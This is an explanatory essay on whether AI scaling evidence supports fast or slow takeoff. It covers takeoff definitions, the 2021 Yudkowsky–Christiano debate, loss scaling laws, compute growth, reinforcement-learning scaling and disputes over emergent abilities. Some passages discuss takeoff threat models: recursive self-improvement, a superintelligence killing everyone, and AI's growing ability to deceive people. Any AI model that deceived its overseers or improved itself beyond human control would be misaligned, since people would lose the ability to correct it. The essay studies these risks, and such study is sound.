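# Which inferences from scaling evidence to AI takeoff speed are sound

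## What does takeoff speed mean, and how do people argue to it from scaling evidence?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. Estimates run from days to decades. The speed matters for safety because developers mostly find faults in their systems by testing or releasing them, and then fix them. They would have time to do this during a takeoff of several years, but might not during one of a few days.

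Nobody has watched a takeoff from beginning to end, so people argue about it from the scaling evidence they have now. They cite the steady improvement of AI models as developers build them larger, the rise of test scores over time, and disputed evidence about whether particular abilities arrive suddenly. Some writers conclude from this evidence that takeoff will be fast, while others conclude from much the same graphs that it will be slow. Both camps rely on the concepts of compute, loss and benchmark.

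Compute is the amount of arithmetic that a set of chips carries out. Training compute goes into making a model, experimental compute into trial runs to find out what works, and inference compute into running finished models. Most scaling evidence shows how some measure of model quality changes with training compute.

Loss is a language model's average error in predicting text. The model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, the larger the error. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Loss falls so regularly as models, datasets and compute grow that researchers fit formulas to it, called scaling laws.

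A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the scoring rule affects how progress looks. *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (Ng, 2024) gives the example of a combination lock that opens only if a model gets ten independent digits right. A model that gets each digit right 90% of the time opens the lock only about a third of the time. A slow rise in accuracy per digit therefore produces a late, steep rise in how often the lock opens.

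### Start, speed and continuity

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, distinguishes when takeoff begins, how fast it proceeds, and whether it is continuous. People in the field call questions about the start date "timelines." The start date is separate from speed because AI could reach human level soon and then take twenty years to get far beyond it, or reach it decades from now and take a month. Takeoff is continuous if progress passes through the intermediate levels without jumps.

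AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would have led one to expect. It expresses the size in years, so an advance worth ten years of progress at the old rate is a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts concedes that how to extend the old trend is a matter of judgment. Because a discontinuity is defined relative to a particular measure, progress can be continuous on one measure and discontinuous on another.

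A continuous rise can still be very fast. World output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes such trends as "continuous, but fast". The industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia, yet it lies on the curve. AI could also make a surprising leap and then improve slowly for years. The start date may affect the speed too. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an early start makes a slow, continuous takeoff more likely, which is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

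Estimates of takeoff speed depend on where the measurement starts. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. In a post on the same work, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave about even odds that this would take less than three years, assuming AI capable of all such tasks arrives by 2100. When he counted only AI research tasks, again from 20% to 100%, the chance of less than three years fell to about 30%. The figures differ because he expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so the speed-up would already be under way when the economy-wide measurement starts.

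### What Christiano meant by "slow"

*Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gives the best-known definition of slow takeoff. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by 3% or 4% a year, so it doubles in about twenty years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

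So a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the fastest economic change on record. He chose the definition to highlight a disagreement about what happens before superintelligence (AI far above human ability). He believes that weaker systems will already have transformed the world, while people who expect a fast takeoff, as he describes them, think that weaker systems will matter little in comparison. For a given arrival date of superintelligence, large changes therefore come earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

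*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates how abrupt this could be with a calculation. Suppose that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from matching human output to three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about an eightieth of human output to parity, which nearly doubled the total, and ordinary human growth supplied the rest. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI went from about one percent of the economy to three quarters of it in five years. If AI output had instead grown tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would have begun when AI output was only an eighth of human output, with no four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff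 would have counted as fast.

People on both sides have objected to the word "slow". In a running commentary on the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called it disingenuous to say that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. He pointed out that the comparison treats the date superintelligence arrives as fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect that date to be later, so on their view the large impact also comes later, counting from today. Raemon's *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* makes the more practical complaint that readers hear "slow" and assume there is plenty of time. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, because people would use AI to improve AI from early on. Raemon would prefer the terms smooth and sharp, or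 soft and hard.

CeSIA's textbook classifies hyperbolic growth as fast takeoff, but Christiano uses "slow takeoff" to mean continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth, so the same curve can be called either fast or slow. It is safer to use "fast" and "slow" only for the time taken, to use "continuous" for the absence of jumps, and to name Christiano when using "slow" in his sense.

### The exchange of 2021

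Yudkowsky and Christiano argued the matter out in a text chat in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

Christiano expects AI to become useful gradually, in one field after another. Once its output in a field matches that of humans, the length of takeoff depends on how long AI takes to become twice as impactful, which he estimates at about a year. He focuses on the rate at which humans and AI together make progress. Once AI has doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. If the intervals kept halving from 12 months, they would never add up to more than 24 months. No process could continue like that forever, but while it lasted, progress would be explosive without any jump. He argues that jumps are unlikely because trillions of dollars will have gone into the field by then and somebody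 will already have found the easy gains. If a system could bring itself to superintelligence in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first. However, he thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people are at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day become willing.

Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will come first but thinks little follows from this, because a precursor with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the effect. His example is that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have not made even a tenth of the progress humans have toward reaching the Moon. Christiano had already answered this example in his essay, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage.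 Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once.

Yudkowsky's second reason is feedback. In a nuclear pile, each fission sets off further fissions, and the multiplication factor is the average number it sets off. The reaction dies away in a pile with a factor of 0.999 but keeps growing in an almost identical pile with a factor of 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement works in a similar way, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it. He also expects world output to stay on trend, without warning, until a superintelligence kills everyone, because regulation delays the use of weaker systems. He notes that designing a vaccine already takes only a day and that the rest of the time goes to bureaucracy.

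Late in the chat Christiano asked whether a curve of loss against model size would look distinctive at the point where AI reached what Yudkowsky calls the real core of generality. Yudkowsky asked in return whether such curves had jumped when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano said they had not really. Yudkowsky then said it would not much trouble his view if the decisive technology made no big jump on existing tasks, so long as it generalised to less popular tasks and improved much faster there. This concession is important because, if his view allows a smooth loss curve right up to the end, such a curve is not evidence for or against it. In a later comment he wrote that both of them were liable to predict the near future by extending straight lines. Christiano suspected that they did disagree about nearer events and offered to bet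 on almost anything, but the chat ended without a bet.

### From compute to takeoff

An argument from scaling evidence to a takeoff speed depends on several intermediate steps, even if the person making it doesn't state them.

1. **Compute to loss.** More training compute lowers the loss by a predictable amount.
2. **Loss to test scores.** A lower loss brings higher benchmark scores, either gradually or in jumps.
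3. **Test scores to real work.** A model that does better on benchmarks also does better at the jobs people are paid for, which are longer and messier and have no answer key.
4. **Real work to faster AI research.** AI that does useful work speeds up the research that produces better AI, taking the whole process together and not only the writing of code.
5. **Faster research to continuing acceleration.** Each round of improvement brings the next one sooner. A single speed-up, however large, is not enough for this. If the acceleration continues through better software alone, with compute and human researchers held fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.
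6. **Capability to change in the world.** More capable AI changes the economy, science or the balance of power at a comparable pace.

The sixth link branches off from the others. AI could advance rapidly inside a few companies while the economy hardly changed, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expects, or it could transform the economy with progress well short of an explosion. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact. It also shows how easily an argument can skip links. It assumes that "effective compute", meaning compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, determines how capable an AI is, and that a more capable AI automates more tasks. These two assumptions replace the first three links. This is a legitimate way to build a model, but the links still have to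 be defended elsewhere.

Ng argues that takeoff will be slow. His evidence is a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who traced apparently sudden abilities to harsh scoring rules. Since the error per token falls slowly with scale, Ng reasons, AI's abilities will grow gradually, including any ability to deceive people, and there will be "plenty of time" to spot problems. His evidence covers the first link and, if the paper is right, part of the second, but he skips the other four. The paper describes gradual change as models get larger, which doesn't establish that change will be gradual from one year to the next. If developers scale up quickly, or if AI begins to speed up AI research, abilities that grow gradually with model size can still grow rapidly over time. Ng's conclusion depends on developers continuing to monitor their systems and probe them for misbehaviour,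 but this helps people notice a problem without giving them longer to deal with it. Schaeffer himself drew a more modest conclusion. He said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if human-level general AI emerges, we should be able to see it coming. Even then, we could have very little time to respond.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers an argument for a fast takeoff. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power grows, that more than a decade of evidence supports them, and that another year or two of the same trend will probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a claim about when takeoff starts. He addresses speed when he adds that AI's ability to build better AI may drive economic growth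 even higher. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, also from 2026, he estimates that AI is perhaps one to two years away from autonomously building its successor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his caveat that continued exponential progress "is not certain".

Scaling laws, strictly speaking, describe loss, so Amodei skips the second and third links when he infers general cognitive capabilities directly from them. He also notes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This is better evidence than the scaling laws because it bears directly on real work and on AI research. He omits the fifth link. When AI builds the next AI, whether progress speeds up depends on how much each round of improvement yields, and he gives no estimate of that. On the sixth link, he thinks it is reasonable to expect that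 such AI could bring extremely rapid growth, but he also reports that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and worries that regulators will hold back AI's benefits.

Each man's argument skips a step, but the missing premise may be true, so pointing out the gap does not refute him. We can assess any argument of this kind by asking whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and, if not, what further premise it needs and what supports that premise. The shortest version is that loss has fallen smoothly, so takeoff will be continuous. This does not follow without the premise that whatever depends on loss, from test scores to the pace of research, also changes smoothly as loss falls. In Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear pile, a smooth change in one quantity produces an abrupt change in another. Whether AI is such a system is an empirical question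 that we cannot answer from the loss curve alone.

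## What does a smooth loss curve say about the pace of AI progress?

Most arguments from scaling go back to a set of measurements that OpenAI published in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and recorded each model's loss on text it had not seen. When they plotted loss against compute on axes where each step is a tenfold increase, the results lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such axes is a power law:

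L = (K / C)^0.050

L is the loss and C is the training compute, assuming the developer picks the best model size for the budget and has plenty of data. K is a constant that sets the height of the line. It depends on how the text is cut into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no deeper meaning to it. The exponent, 0.050, sets the steepness. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, or about a millionfold increase.

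This formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss to nearly zero, and no predictor can know exactly what a writer will put next. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening but said it had to come. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the limit into the formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to more than 400 training runs. The compute used in training is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

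Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated the floor at 1.69 and the exponents α and β at 0.34 and 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and estimated a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed.

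Gains look much larger once the floor is subtracted from the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Ten times the compute, used to enlarge the model and the data by the same factor, would lower the loss to 1.92. That is a fall of about 3% of the total loss, or a third of the part that training can remove.

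### Putting dates on the curve

Neither formula includes time as a variable. The horizontal axis is compute, so the curve is the same whether a developer takes a month or a century to move along it. To get a pace from the curve, one also needs the growth rate of compute, which depends on budgets, chip factories and power supplies.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The compute of the ten largest models at any time grew 5.3-fold a year, but this slowed to about 4.2-fold after 2018. The compute of language models grew more than ninefold a year from 2017 while they were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds, then slowed to about fivefold around 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives a growth rate of fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020.

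Kaplan and colleagues' exponent then converts each growth rate into a pace:

| Growth of training compute per year | Fall in loss per year | Time to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.5% | 15 years |
| 4-fold | 6.7% | 10 years |
| 5-fold | 7.7% | 8.6 years |
| 100-fold (hypothetical) | 21% | 3 years |

Training compute has historically grown by a factor of four to five a year, and at that rate the loss falls by about 7% a year. The percentage is smaller if the formula includes a floor, meaning a level of loss that more compute cannot remove. Starting from Chinchilla, a year of fivefold growth in compute lowers the total loss by 2% and the part above the floor by a quarter.

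The growth rate is the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and run length has a natural limit. It argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the yearly fall in loss would shrink by more than a third, even if the scaling law stayed the same.

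### Extending the trend a little further

The safest inference from a smooth loss curve is that it will continue somewhat beyond the largest run so far if the developer keeps the same training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues' compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, so extending the line from the lower part of that range would have repeatedly given roughly correct predictions.

Chinchilla was a more practical test. The experiments in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods stopped at 3 × 10^21 operations, less than a hundredth of what Chinchilla would use. They predicted from such runs that DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was far too big for its training budget. They then used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, on over four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This confirmed a prediction about how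 to divide compute between model size and data, not a forecast of the loss itself. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, complain that neither of the classic papers checked its fitted laws against larger runs, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek did so in 2024.

Companies have strong reasons to make such checks before they pay for a large training run. *How scaling changes model behavior*, a post by the researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the next generation of models is largely "de-risked" for this reason. Lambert thinks that a sudden break in the curve is extremely unlikely, and that if the curve does bend, the loss will just fall a little more slowly toward the end of training. He thinks nobody has the information to settle the matter for models many years away.

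There are good reasons for this caution about long extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight bend in their data, so straight lines through the small, middle and large runs gave different predictions. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the loss floor has a standard error of 0.03, which is a fifth of the removable loss that Chinchilla had left. No agreed theory predicts where the trend ends, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls it an open question why this kind of loss follows a power law at all.

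The condition about the recipe matters just as much, because a smooth curve shows what one way of training will yield, and somebody may be about to find a better one. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. The results differed partly because the earlier team had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how much each training step changes the model) for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. The 2020 curve was smooth, but developers who followed the advice based on it were wasting compute.

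### Do diminishing returns in loss mean diminishing returns in ability?

In January 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a pessimistic reading of the scaling laws. He pointed out that people cite these laws as the reason for the AI boom even though the laws show very poor returns, and he called this the scaling paradox.

OpenAI published a chart with its model o1 in which scores on a mathematics competition rise in a straight line. The chart plots compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take needing exponentially more resources for linear gains as a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least that the method is close to brute force. The best-known models followed the same pattern. GPT-3 was a clear advance on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, but each used about 70 times the compute of the one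 before, and in most areas of life people would expect a clear advance from 70 times the resources.

Ord then turned to the 2020 graphs. Both axes are logarithmic, and the plotting software stretched them so that the line runs from corner to corner, which hides how shallow the slope is. He defined accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so that half the loss counts as twice the accuracy. The compute required then grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy desired. That is far above the powers computer scientists have in mind when they generally call polynomial growth tractable, which are rarely above three. Ord considers Hoffmann and colleagues' curve even worse, because it bends away from a power law in the unfavourable direction. He thinks better algorithms don't solve the problem, because they divide the compute required by some factor each year but leave the exponent unchanged.

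The argument is correct about loss, but it applies to ability only if loss, or its reciprocal, measures how good a model is. Halving the total loss takes a million times the compute under Kaplan and colleagues' law, but halving only the removable part, above the floor, takes about fifty times the compute with Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents. Both are reasonable ways to describe improvement, and we can't tell from the loss data which one better measures usefulness.

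Small changes in loss may also matter a great deal in long tasks. Lambert compares a language model to a chip factory with a thousand consecutive steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 36.8% of the output survives, but at 99.99% about 90% does. The comparison is useful but generous to scaling, since it assumes a tenfold cut in errors. If the error rate per step fell only as fast as Kaplan and colleagues' loss, ten times the compute would raise the yield from 37% to 41%. If it fell as fast as the removable part of the loss, the yield would reach 51%. Real errors need not follow either measure, and whether loss can predict test scores is a separate question.

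So we can't infer from diminishing returns in loss whether returns in ability are diminishing too. Ord did not conclude that progress would be slow. He thought the enthusiasm for scaling made sense because developers had a lot of room to increase spending, and because a system that could replace much of human labour would be worth an enormous outlay. He added that AI might become good enough to improve itself before the money ran out, and that somebody might discover a kind of learning that scales far better. His point about cost holds whichever unit we use to measure progress. Progress through scale has relied on exponential growth in spending, with Epoch AI estimating that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If spending levelled off, this source of progress would fade quickly.

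### Why smooth does not mean slow

People often confuse diminishing returns to compute with diminishing returns over time. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to some measure of ability. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about seventeen months, so ability rises by the same amount every seventeen months. Progress slows only if compute's growth rate falls.

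The table above shows that a smooth loss curve does not imply slow progress. All four rows describe the same curve, and in the last row the loss halves in three years without any jump. An argument for slow takeoff such as Ng's therefore needs separate evidence of a limit on how fast developers will move along the curve.

Scaling laws don't support a fast takeoff on their own either. If compute grows at a steady rate, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives the same percentage fall in loss every year. An argument for acceleration needs another cause, usually AI that does AI research. If AI started to find better algorithms quickly, developers would keep switching to new training recipes, each with a lower loss curve. Each curve could be smooth while the best available loss fell steeply over time. Someone looking for early signs of a takeoff would therefore learn more from a graph of loss over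 time than from any graph of loss against compute.

### What the classic laws leave out

The formulas describe one kind of training on one body of text. Developers have changed both, and some of the most important progress since 2020 came from those changes.

Of the things that affect a loss curve, the training data is the easiest to overlook. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a web corpus and on computer code, and found that model size and data should still grow about equally. But the loss itself differs greatly between kinds of text, and not according to how hard people find them. Chinchilla's loss was 0.67 bits per byte on general web pages and only 0.34 on code from GitHub. Code is difficult to write, but its strict patterns make it easier to predict than a blog full of unfamiliar names and opinions. A model can lower its average loss by getting better at either.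 If a developer replaces gossip with mathematics in the training data, the new model may be much more useful, but its loss is no longer comparable with the old model's.

Better algorithms also shift the curve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. An extrapolation from compute alone that assumed the 2019 training recipe would have missed this entire reduction.

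### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

The classic scaling laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Their biggest omission is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and which developers rely on for models that reason at length or work as agents. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, a program scores the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Success is measured as the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%, so researchers needed a different formula.

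Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped curve after experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip):

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000, and the later results stayed close to the prediction. The prediction was similarly close for a larger model when they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

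They also found that the ceiling depends on the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. A bigger model also had a higher ceiling. Each ceiling therefore applies to one model, one method and one set of problems, not to AI in general. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes such curves as very far from the pretraining power law. These curves let a developer predict the end of a run from its beginning, but the developer has to fit the constants again for each starting model.

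Extrapolating by a factor of two or three also doesn't settle the long-run shape of the curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and within the fitted range the two were often nearly indistinguishable. When they extended training to almost twice the compute, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while the copy also trained on code levelled off as the S-curve predicts. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning. Someone arguing about takeoff could therefore use the same early data to support either endless gains or an approaching plateau.

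Pretraining loss still matters when models are then trained with reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied both stages in chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, in 36 combinations. At a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted how often a model would solve a puzzle at the first attempt. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern, though both tests are far smaller than frontier training. The relationship between compute and pretraining loss therefore seems somewhat informative about performance after reinforcement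 learning.

Outside language models, whether a predictable trend appears can depend on the measure. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores were hard to extrapolate because they don't rise evenly as an agent learns. The researchers then compared every pair of agents on the same set of levels and converted the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and allowed predictions up to a hundredfold beyond the fitted range. In Starpilot, ten times the compute added about 240 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent wins about four comparisons in five. But in part of the Craftax range the best model size shrank as compute grew, and the researchers argue from this that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments. A trend found in mathematics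 or games is therefore weak evidence about tasks with very different rewards.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the conversion to calendar time, because developers initially used little compute for it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A developer starting from DeepSeek's proportions could increase reinforcement learning compute about 27-fold before it equalled pretraining compute, and this increase could be much faster than the growth in total compute. Developers have reason to want a larger share for reinforcement learning. For the smallest chess model that Shen and colleagues compared, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. But the share cannot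 keep rising, so gains from this shift would arrive quickly for a few years and then slow to the pace that total compute allows.

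## Can abilities be predicted from the loss, or do they appear suddenly?

Forecasting a model's loss isn't enough to predict which tasks the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the tokens that determine success at a task like three-digit addition are a tiny part of that text. Researchers have therefore compared small and large models task by task. On many tasks, scores rise steadily with size, but on some, every small model does no better than guessing while a larger one does well.

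Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called such abilities emergent. By their definition, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it just by extending the trend from the smaller models. They gathered dozens of examples from earlier work. In most of them the model saw a few solved examples in its prompt and then had to answer a new question without further training. These are some of the points at which scores first rose clearly above chance:

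| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
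| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

Experts can fail to predict such a jump, as happened with the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that a different architecture might fix this. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design, but its score rose well above chance between the 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions.

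Wei and colleagues did not consider these thresholds fixed, since better training data can bring an ability to smaller models. They also raised the objection that later dominated the debate, that a scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers could make steady improvement look like a jump. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling among small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered scoring rules at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on many classification tasks and the falling loss did not let them predict where a jump would come.

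### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a mathematical model. They start from the loss per token on a task's answers and suppose, for illustration, that it follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

L = (N / c)^α

Here c is a constant and α is negative, so larger models have a lower loss. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Therefore

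p = e^(−L)

As N grows, L falls toward zero and p rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that a correct answer is n tokens long and that the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chances multiply:

exact-match score = p^n = e^(−nL)

For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
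|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right, and errors are independent, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand right. At 0.80 it gets about one in nine, and at 0.99 about nine in ten. The share of correct answers therefore barely changes at first and then rises sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but assuming that they are reproduces the general shape of the published graphs.

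Scores on multiple-choice questions can jump even though the answer is a single token, because the usual rule gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.30 to 0.49 gains nothing, but a further rise to 0.51 gets the full point. Small tests add to the effect, since a model whose true accuracy is one in a thousand will usually score zero on a hundred questions and seem to lack the ability.

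The formula also implies that the loss per token must fall about 22-fold for the exact-match score to climb from 10% to 90%, however long the answer is. Average loss on text falls far more slowly, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute in Kaplan and colleagues' measurements. If a score jumps that far within one or two orders of magnitude of compute, the explanation has to assume that the loss on that task falls much faster than the average. The task loss may well fall smoothly, but showing this requires measuring errors on the task itself, because the scaling laws describe only average loss.

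### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues made such measurements on GPT-3 because OpenAI let outsiders query four versions of it, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. Exact-match scores showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved steadily with size.

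They then returned to exact match but generated many more test questions. They found that even the smallest model did better than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n predicts. Four models are few for judging how smooth a curve is, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. But they applied both metrics to the same outputs, so the experiment does show that exact match produced the visible jump.

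Most other models with reported jumps were closed to outsiders, so for BIG-Bench the researchers analysed published results. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities, jumps occurred under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and two of these, exact match and the multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This count is weak evidence on its own, because those two metrics are also among the most common ways to score a test. The researchers could check more directly with Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. Where LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. Anyone who searches that many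 combinations will probably find some jumps by chance.

Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One network compressed small photographs and reconstructed them, and its average error fell smoothly as the network grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Another network's accuracy rose gradually at classifying single handwritten characters but jumped when it had to get every character in a sequence right.

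The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models. The three researchers wrote that some previously reported abilities appear to be mirages and that nothing in their paper rules out real ones. Schaeffer went further when speaking to Stanford HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

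### Does it matter if the metric causes the jump?

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help test whether a model can add.

Wei also argued that softer metrics don't always remove the jump. On a BIG-Bench task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss had a large kink, and several metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same model size. On some other tasks, scores fell over several model sizes before rising sharply, and he doubted that any change of metric would make this look smooth.

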